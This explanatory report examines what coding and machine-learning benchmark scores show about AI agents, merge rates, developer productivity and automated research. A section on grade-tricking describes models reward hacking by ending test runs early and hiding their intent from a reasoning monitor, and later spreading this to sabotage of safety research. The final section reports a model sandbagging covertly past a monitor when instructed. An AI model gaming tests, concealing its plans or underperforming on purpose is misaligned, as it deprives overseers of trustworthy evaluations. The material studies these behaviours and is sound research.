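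Training on tasks that don't look like bug repair can also make agents better at it. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, trained a model on artificial exercises, such as finding a function in a project or tracing which code depends on it. Its score rose by 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.9 on a benchmark about writing tests and 5.1 on one about building software libraries. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports that training on pull requests and agent runs also raised scores on short programming problems and science questions.

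### Transfer to research-like tasks

Imitation can produce skills that depend on one scaffold. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, an untrained model submitted valid predictions in 71.0% of MLE-Dojo tasks. After the model had imitated runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from a different scaffold, the figure fell to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks raised it to 83.9%. However, neither kind of training changed the model's medal count when it worked in AIDE on MLE-bench Lite, where it won three medals in each case.

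Two teams tested their models on ten tasks from NatureBench, where an agent gets the data from a published scientific paper and tries to match or beat the paper's result. With the scaffold unchanged, the *Frontis-MA1* model matched the published result on seven tasks, up from five before training. Du and colleagues report a rise from four to seven, and their model beat the published result by more than 10% on five tasks, up from none. But their training included science tasks built in the same way as NatureBench's, so the gain may not come from Kaggle practice.

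Du and colleagues also had their model improve a scaffold for solving competition mathematics problems. A small fixed model solved 43.7% of problems from other years with the trained model's scaffold, compared with 23.3% with the untrained model's. This is better evidence of a general skill in running experiments, because a mathematics scaffold is quite different from a Kaggle submission.

All these tests still have a fixed target, either a published result or the share of problems solved. *Frontis-MA1* acknowledges that its system is better at optimising solutions than at judging "which ideas deserve to be pursued". The system's reward depends on how well a program scored, so a promising idea that fails on the first attempt receives no reward.

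### When a model learns to trick the grade

When an agent finds a shortcut during training, the shortcut earns a reward, so the model becomes more likely to use it again, whereas a shortcut found during a test affects one score. Dan and colleagues cite studies that observed models tampering with rewards during training and trying to conceal it.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe a reasoning model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. For example, it ended the program before all the tests had run, and the grader counted this as success. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning, where it sometimes stated its plan. The researchers then tried penalising such reasoning during training. This reduced cheating at first, but under strong training pressure the model kept cheating and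 stopped writing down its intention, which made the cheating harder to detect.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) asked whether learning to cheat on tests affects other behaviour. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began misbehaving in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with people who had harmful aims and sabotaging safety research. Ordinary training on safe conversations improved its behaviour in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

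Three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. Under the third measure, the model still cheated, but this led to less misbehaviour in other situations. Anthropic attributes this to the model no longer associating the shortcut with wrongdoing. The researchers had supplied the cheating methods and chosen tasks vulnerable to them, so the experiment shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

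### Goodhart's law and the choices developers make

Developers also optimise for scores when they choose which version of a system to release or report. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. For a benchmark, the regularity is that better systems get higher scores. Goodhart's law predicts that a score will become a worse guide to ability among systems that people have chosen or changed to raise it.

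Choosing alone can have this effect. Suppose a system's score $S$ is the sum of its true ability $Q$ and luck, both normally distributed and independent, and luck averages zero. The expected ability of a system that scores $s$ is

$$E[Q \mid S=s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_L^2}\,(s-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_L$ are the standard deviations of ability and luck. If a developer's prompts differ by about one point in true ability and two points in luck, the fraction is 0.2. A prompt that scores five points above average is then probably only about one point better.

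A chart in *Frontis-MA1* shows each model with whichever scaffold gave it the best MLE-bench Lite result. In tests by Du and colleagues, Nex-N2.5-mini won medals in 47.0% of attempts with one scaffold and 36.4% with another, while GLM-5.3 did better with the second. Each difference may come partly from the scaffold and partly from luck, and choosing the higher score keeps the benefit of both.

Deliberate tuning changes a system to suit the test. Ko and colleagues trained a model to predict the output of candidate programs, using 497,056 programs from 17 MLE-bench Lite competitions, then tested it on new programs for the same 17. It predicted the output correctly 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for a much larger model without this training. They say they deliberately used the same competitions for training and testing. The result is useful to someone running many programs on one problem,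 but it doesn't show that the predictor would work on a new competition.

Yang and colleagues found that they could specialise a model in particular software projects with only a small loss in performance elsewhere. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so a developer could raise a model's score considerably by specialising it in Django. Yang and colleagues avoided this by excluding all 12 SWE-bench projects from their training data.

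More test runs reduce the role of luck in choosing between versions, but they don't expose tuning, because a system tuned to certain tasks will do well on them every time. Exposing tuning requires tasks that played no part in development. Zhang and colleagues used 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks to choose among versions of their model and reported results only on the other tasks. Mehta and colleagues decided in advance to report the last version's results. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes making new splits of the data from old Kaggle competitions for training, partly to keep the model from adapting to one fixed benchmark.

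### The case for a shared target

A common benchmark also helps researchers find out which methods work. *SERA* (2026), a paper on a method for training coding agents, describes some other benchmarks as more comprehensive. It still uses SWE-bench Verified for all its tests because more methods and models have results on that benchmark, and researchers better understand what can distort those results.

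Among open models with roughly 30 billion parameters, reported scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly, from 20.6% in December 2024 to 40.2% in April 2025 and 64.0% in February 2026. The first two models started from the same base model, which solved about 7% before this training. The third started from a stronger one that already solved 22.0%, so training data doesn't explain the whole rise. The scores also can't rule out that developers were tuning to the benchmark, because they come from the benchmark itself.

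Gains on other benchmarks are better evidence of broader improvement. Mehta and colleagues trained a model on tasks in much the same format as SWE-bench, and it improved at building features and whole systems, which it had not been trained to do. Nobody can tell how fast agents would have improved if developers had shared a different target or none. But those gains are hard to explain as mere adaptation to one set of tests, so at least some of the effort spent on such tasks has produced more capable software agents.

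## From passing tests to usable software

A patch is useful to a real project only once the maintainers merge it, and they look at more than the tests. A patch that does what the issue asked gets full credit on SWE-bench even if it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions, or is so convoluted that nobody will want to change it later.

Code that works may also not be useful. Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the query engine Apache DataFusion, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* still seeing a lot of AI-written code that solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom instead of the cause. SWE-bench can't test whether an agent would avoid the first two mistakes, because every task starts from an issue that a project had already chosen to resolve.

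### How many passing patches maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers, who decide what code their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written and 47 human-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The AI patches came from Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

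METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written it. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes, as they would in their own project, and gave their main reason. The projects' usual automatic checks couldn't run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to object to a lack of new tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

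The human patches show how strict or changeable the reviewers were. Real projects had merged all of them, yet the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore treats 68% as the most that an agent could reasonably get:

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with a patch that maintainers accept}}{0.68}.$$

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. A patch that fails the tests counts as rejected. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

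On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures imply the averages below:

| Measure, averaged over the five models | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | about 58% |
| Maintainers accept the patch | about 23% |
| Maintainers accept the patch, adjusted | about 33% |

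Maintainers would thus turn away about 60% of the passing patches, or about 40% after the adjustment, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

The adjustment is rougher than the standard error suggests, because METR left out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches that their projects had merged years before. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap too large. But a gap remains across this range, and METR found a very similar one when it counted as accepted any patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that lower standard.

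The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

### Why they rejected the rest

Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue properly or broke other code, which means the tests had missed a fault. Others worked but were rejected for their quality, for example because they were wordy or didn't follow the project's standards.

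The reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. The resolve rate doesn't show these differences, which would matter to a developer choosing between two agents with similar test scores.

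METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores. The estimated difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn it was reversed.

The researchers also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but a forecast based on test results alone could start from a figure several times too high.

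The agents had one attempt each and no feedback. A human contributor who gets a comment about style usually fixes the problem and resubmits, and many of these agents could presumably have done the same. METR says it isn't claiming the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap shouldn't be subtracted from the scores of current models.

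### What happens after a merge

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests as for the human ones. If 10% of the human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. About 70% of the fixes to an agent's work came from that same agent. People and agents may have taken on different kinds of changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate code quality.

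Maintainers' impressions of recent agents differ. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) estimates that AI is involved in 80% of the pull requests he gets for SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. He writes that AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to roughly right within about a year. His account is compatible with Lamb's, since agents may have become good at fixing bugs while the people directing them still choose poor problems.

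Reviewers want some things that aren't in the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they didn't reject pull requests just because AI wrote them. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it that made sense in the project, checks beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work instead.

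### Benchmarks with other standards

Several newer benchmarks are meant to grade some of this. One is FrontierCode 2.0, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people measure such products. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They wrote criteria for each task and marked some as blocking. A patch that fails a blocking criterion scores 0, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

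Many criteria cover requirements that the instructions don't state but a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The standard may be higher than projects require. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding faults in rare cases. Some of the merged human patches would therefore probably lose marks too.

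Real-SWE, from another vendor, Specific Labs, keeps an automatic grader but uses private code licensed from companies. In one task, a billing service sends every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, some collect no tax, and certain customers are exempt whatever the business does. The agent has to find out how the existing code represents these cases and connect that code to the outside service.

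Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%. Each made eight attempts at each task, but there were only ten tasks. Repeated attempts measure how consistent an agent is on those tasks, not how well it would do on others, so the five-point lead is weak evidence that Claude Fable 5.1 is better overall.

SWE Atlas, from Scale AI, covers work other than fixing issues. In its 284 tasks, agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests, or refactor code. For refactoring, Raghavendra and colleagues ran tests to check that the program behaved as before, and had a language model judge the patch against a checklist written by engineers. One checklist item, for example, is whether the agent removed the old functions that its new one replaced. On tests alone, every model would pass 60 to 80% of the refactoring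 tasks. Pass rates on the checklist were roughly 15 to 40 points lower, mostly because agents left the restructuring half done.

One of the questions about a codebase is why an email service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the service, created two contacts with the same reply address, and showed a reply going to the wrong person. It never tried an address that matched no contact, which the question also covered, so it failed the task. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43% of attempts, the highest rate among the models tested in spring 2026, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 29% of the tasks.

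The Remote Labor Index includes architectural drawings, 3D models, animation, audio and data analysis as well as web applications. The Decoder reports that its 240 freelance projects have a combined value of $144,000, or about $600 each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

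When the paper *Remote Labor Index* came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Even these projects come with a clear brief and the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such projects to go along with real usefulness, but say that high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

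### One model, four very different scores

The same model can look nearly perfect or fairly weak, depending on the benchmark:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Real-SWE | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 42.8% | 33.8% | about 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 17.7% | 18.8% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | not given | 38.8% | not given |

The percentages measure different things. On SWE-Bench Pro V2 and Real-SWE, they are shares of tasks or attempts that pass a grader. On FrontierCode, they are average marks, so a score of 42.8% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 42.8% of the patches. On the Remote Labor Index, they are shares of projects that match a professional's work. Scaffolds and reasoning settings also differ.

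One likely cause of the spread is that some benchmarks' instructions reveal more than others. SWE-Bench Pro V2 states every new behaviour that a hidden test checks, while FrontierCode leaves the agent to infer much of it. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 solved only a third as many tasks without the written requirements as with them.

Stricter grading is another cause, and the evidence for it is more direct because METR and SWE Atlas each graded the same patches in two ways. In both studies, adding a maintainer's judgement or a checklist to the tests lowered the results by tens of points. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra, so the size of the effect on its scores is unknown.

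The choice of tasks also matters. Cognition made the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 larger and harder than those in the previous version. Models may remember public projects but not Real-SWE's private ones. A model that fails to produce a good animation for the Remote Labor Index may still be an excellent programmer. All of these conditions change at once from one benchmark to the next, so nobody can work out how much each contributes.

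Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra score within the margin of error of each other on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but GPT-6 Astra leads by 25 points on FrontierCode and 15 on Real-SWE. Models can score about the same on a benchmark with clear instructions and a nearly perfect top score, yet differ when they have more to work out for themselves.

### Whether developers get more done

People mostly use coding agents as tools, so another way to measure the agents' usefulness is to test whether people work faster with them. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. For each task a developer planned to do, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the best models could already solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and meeting maintainers' standards makes this result slightly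 less surprising.

A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) compares the results:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

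Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long a task had taken.

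Surveys give much higher figures. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that is nice to have but not important. Both sets of answers may be too high. Developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, and METR's own staff, who know that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

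The newest experiment gives everyone the same task, which prevents people from holding back the tasks where AI helps most. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes, or further trains, an existing model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the experiment compares two models, it can't show how either compares with working without AI. The task also had a single number to improve, much like an MLE-bench competition.

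Studies of whole companies and large groups of developers can show whether faster coding leads to more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms up to March 2026 and compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives figures from a study of 100,000 developers by economists at MIT and the Wharton School. Both found that the gains shrink on the way from code to product:

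| Effect of coding agents | 718 firms | 100,000 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +741% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +65% |
| Finished work | no significant change in completed tasks | +20% in software releases |

The first study measures whole firms, including employees who hardly use the tools, while the second follows individual developers who adopted them. This may explain much of the difference in effect size. Lines of code are a poor measure in any case, since an agent can write a long solution when a short one would do. Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks at the firms.

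They trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Apache DataFusion had the same problem in 2026. Its open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb points out that creating a pull request now takes much less effort than reviewing it.

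## What a high score is taken to imply about automated research

Chan and colleagues thought a high score on MLE-bench would indicate something about an agent's research ability, and AI companies have used such scores to help judge whether a model is safe to release. But research involves much more than writing code, so an agent could be an excellent engineer and still speed up research only modestly. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, coding agents produced more code but no measurable increase in finished work, because people still had to review the code.

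### What Chan and colleagues claimed and conceded

In their paper's ethics statement, Chan and colleagues write that a model able to solve a large share of the competitions could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. They worry that agents able to improve their own training code might improve the most advanced models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than anyone can understand the consequences.

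The MLE-bench paper acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't cover everything AI research requires. Its competitions have clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data, and a clear metric. A real project may not start with a clear problem, and finding the right data and metric is often part of the work. The paper says the benchmark still tests many core skills, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and debugging models that perform badly.

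The claim and the concession are compatible, since Chan and colleagues wrote only "likely" and "many". They also use "open-ended" loosely. Elsewhere they call MLE-bench's problems more open-ended than SWE-bench's, although every MLE-bench problem has a fixed metric. In this sense, a task is open-ended if the agent has to find its own way to a given goal. A high score is good evidence that an agent can do this, but much weaker evidence that it could choose the goal.

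The best agents now win medals in 70 to 80% of the competitions, which is surely a large fraction. But since 2024, developers have built scaffolds for Kaggle, given agents lessons from hundreds of other competitions and trained models on similar tasks. An agent specialised in this way may be good at little else. Claude Code is a general-purpose tool, so its 73.3% supports the claim better than the same score from an agent specialised for Kaggle would.

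### The stages of a research project

Suppose a researcher suspects that duplicate documents in the training data make a language model worse. The project might have eight stages:

1. **Choosing a question:** decide that duplicates are worth studying, rather than something else.
2. **Forming a hypothesis:** propose that duplicates make the model memorise text instead of learning general patterns.
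3. **Choosing a measure:** decide what "worse" means, such as lower exam scores or more copied text.
4. **Designing experiments:** plan to train small models with and without duplicates, on equal amounts of text.
5. **Building:** write the program that removes duplicates, and set up the training.
6. **Running:** start the training runs, watch them and restart any that crash.
7. **Interpreting:** work out whether a small improvement is due to chance, and whether it would also appear in a much larger model.
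8. **Deciding to stop:** publish, run more experiments or drop the idea.

Real projects move back and forth between these stages, and other people divide the work differently. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also includes searching the literature and forming a team, which neither benchmark tests.

| Stage | SWE-bench | MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Supplied: the issue | Supplied: the competition |
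| Forming a hypothesis | Tested: what causes the bug | Tested: what might improve the predictions |
| Choosing a measure | Supplied: the hidden tests | Supplied: the metric, though the agent must find a way to estimate its score |
| Designing experiments | Tested on a small scale: how to reproduce the bug | Tested: what to try in 24 hours |
| Building | Tested | Tested |
| Running | Tested, mostly with short runs | Tested, often with runs that take hours |
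| Interpreting | Tested narrowly: what an error reveals about the bug | Tested narrowly: which program is better |
| Deciding to stop | Partly tested: when to submit. Omitted: dropping the question | Partly tested: which program to submit. Omitted: dropping the question |

An MLE-bench agent has to find out which program predicts best, but not why. If it guesses wrongly about what will help, it usually learns this within hours from a lower validation score. In the project on duplicates, an experiment could succeed although the researcher's explanation was wrong. The cleaned data might produce a better model only because the program also removed a lot of badly written text. To discover this, the researcher would have to think of the possibility and design another experiment to test it, even though the score had already improved.

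### Necessary, sufficient or predictive

Someone who cites a benchmark score as evidence about research could mean that the tested skills are necessary for research, that they are sufficient, or that the score predicts success at research, and each claim needs different evidence.

Automated research plausibly requires an agent that can build and run experiments, since most machine learning research involves writing and debugging code. It is less plausible that it requires a high score on these benchmarks. A good researcher may be unable to eliminate the last few errors per thousand predictions in a Kaggle submission, and research doesn't require guessing the function name that an unfair SWE-bench test expects.

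The claim that a high score is sufficient for automated research is hard to defend, because both benchmarks supply the question and the measure. Claude Fable 5.1, which solves 99.1% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, also provides evidence against it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers this model and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. In it, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, as it had concluded for Claude Opus 5. When staff used the model in their own work, it often stated easily checked guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, and failed to verify important claims. It also sometimes repeated actions that weren't working. These are largely failures to interpret results carefully and to recognise when to stop, which the benchmarks test only narrowly.

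Anthropic is judging its own model here and doesn't publish the examples. Replacing a research staff is also a far higher standard than carrying out many open-ended tasks, so this evidence doesn't refute Chan and colleagues.

Chan and colleagues' claim is closest to a prediction. A score can predict research ability even if the skills it measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for research, much as school exams can predict success in jobs that involve no exams. Testing this would require comparing many agents' benchmark scores with their success at actual research. The agents should date from about the same time, because models have improved at almost everything since 2023, so almost any two measures will rise together from older models to newer ones. Chan and colleagues present their claim as a belief and report no such comparison. In 2024, they had no agent that could solve a large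 fraction of the benchmark.

### How much faster engineering speeds up research

An agent that could only build and run experiments would still save researchers time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent on engineering. If an agent makes the engineering ten times faster, that part takes 6 days. The other 40 days don't change, so the whole project takes 46 days, about 2.2 times faster than before.

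In general, if engineering takes a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The result depends heavily on the share:

| Engineering's share of the project | Speed-up if engineering is 10 times faster | Speed-up if engineering takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
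| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

If engineering takes 60% of a project's time, even an agent that did it instantly could not make the project more than 2.5 times faster. Once engineering is ten times faster, the other stages take up about 87% of the time that remains.

The calculation assumes that the stages don't overlap, that the team does the same amount of engineering as before, and that the other stages take as long as they did. Changing these assumptions can matter as much as changing the share. If people need 10 extra days to check the agent's work, the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.8. If the team instead spends 20 of the 60 engineering days waiting for training runs that the agent can't shorten, it falls to 1.6. But faster experiments could also shorten other stages, since a team that can quickly test five hypotheses may not need to spend long choosing among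 them. Or the team might take as long as before but run many more experiments, which could give a better answer.

If agents produce ideas and results faster than people can check them, checking becomes the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

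Testing an idea in biology may take weeks of laboratory work, whereas in machine learning the test is often another program, which an agent can write and run. The bottleneck in AI research may therefore be something else, such as the supply of computing power or the judgement needed to interpret results.

### How AI companies use the scores

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. If a benchmark score helps determine whether a model has reached a threshold, it can affect whether and how a company releases that model.

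OpenAI has used both benchmarks to assess risks from its models. In August 2024, it used SWE-bench Verified as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of risk from model autonomy, but warned that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of that level and needed other tests alongside it. In its system card for o1, OpenAI used MLE-bench to measure progress towards models that improve themselves. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a separate category for AI self-improvement. OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under this version, did not reach the High threshold in that category. The system card for GPT-5.2 lists MLE-bench in the same category, along with PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published AI research.

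The tests have since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places that model below High in self-improvement and describes five tests:

| Test | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | Find and fix bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that took researchers hours or days |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a target quality in less time |
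| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing model's score on a given benchmark within five hours |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning competition problems |

MLE-Bench Revised keeps the most informative of the original competitions and replaces others with problems from 2025 and 2026. An agent may check up to three submissions against the hidden test set, which the original rules don't allow. OpenAI then ranks the agent's solution against strong AI solutions produced with extra computing, rather than against human entries. The result therefore can't be compared with a medal rate or used to judge how the agent would do against people. OpenAI describes the revised benchmark as more informative than the original but closer to saturation.

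These tests are closer to the work of an AI company than most Kaggle competitions are, but OpenAI still supplies nearly all the questions and measures. In NanoGPT, for example, the score is the percentage by which the agent reduces the training time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times faster. OpenAI cautions that success with such a small model doesn't show an ability to design and operate the largest training runs. The debugging test gives the agent somewhat less direction, since six of its tasks require finding misbehaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on this test, below the level OpenAI would treat as a sign of High capability.

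Anthropic has moved further away from benchmarks. A model crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. For the latter, the company looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace. Anthropic did not run its automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. Instead, it relied mainly on staff observations from using the model and on internal measures of how fast the company's research was progressing.

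Anthropic also uses a test called CoBench, in which a model gets the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they were at a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so a lower score is evidence that a model can't. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85%. It also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Even a test built from a company's real problems can therefore rank two similar models in the wrong order.

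Watching a model at work can reveal weaknesses at any stage of research, including stages that benchmarks skip. But the evidence is slow to appear and hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic says its measures of acceleration lag behind events, and it has withheld many of them from the public. It had METR test the model and reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own. OpenAI's card describes outside tests of GPT-6 Astra's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement.

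Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has critical capability levels for machine learning research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, reports that the company has added lower levels that trigger an assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Chan and colleagues proposed using MLE-bench under Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, but their proposal doesn't show that either company adopted it.

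### When a low score is reassuring

A low score is evidence that a model is not dangerous only if a dangerous model would probably have scored higher. Suppose evaluators start with a 20% suspicion that a model can do the kind of research that worries them. A model that can't do it gets a low score 90% of the time. If $q$ is the chance that a capable model also gets a low score, then

$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{low score}) = \frac{0.2\,q}{0.2\,q + 0.8 \times 0.9}.$$

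| Conditions of the test | $q$ | Remaining suspicion after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Good scaffold, enough time, full effort | 5% | 1.4% |
| Poor scaffold or too little time | 60% | 14% |
| A capable model imitates a weaker one | 90% | 20% |

GPT-4o won far more medals on MLE-bench in its best scaffold than in its worst, so a company that had tried only the worst would have badly underestimated the model. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Unfair tests also lead to underestimates. OpenAI screened the SWE-bench tasks in 2024 partly because the original benchmark systematically underestimated how well models could work by themselves. It later warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

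Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to rule out. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a software engineering test, the monitor caught none of GPT-6 Astra's sandbagging. The model was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it held back in its real safety tests. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did try to sandbag covertly.

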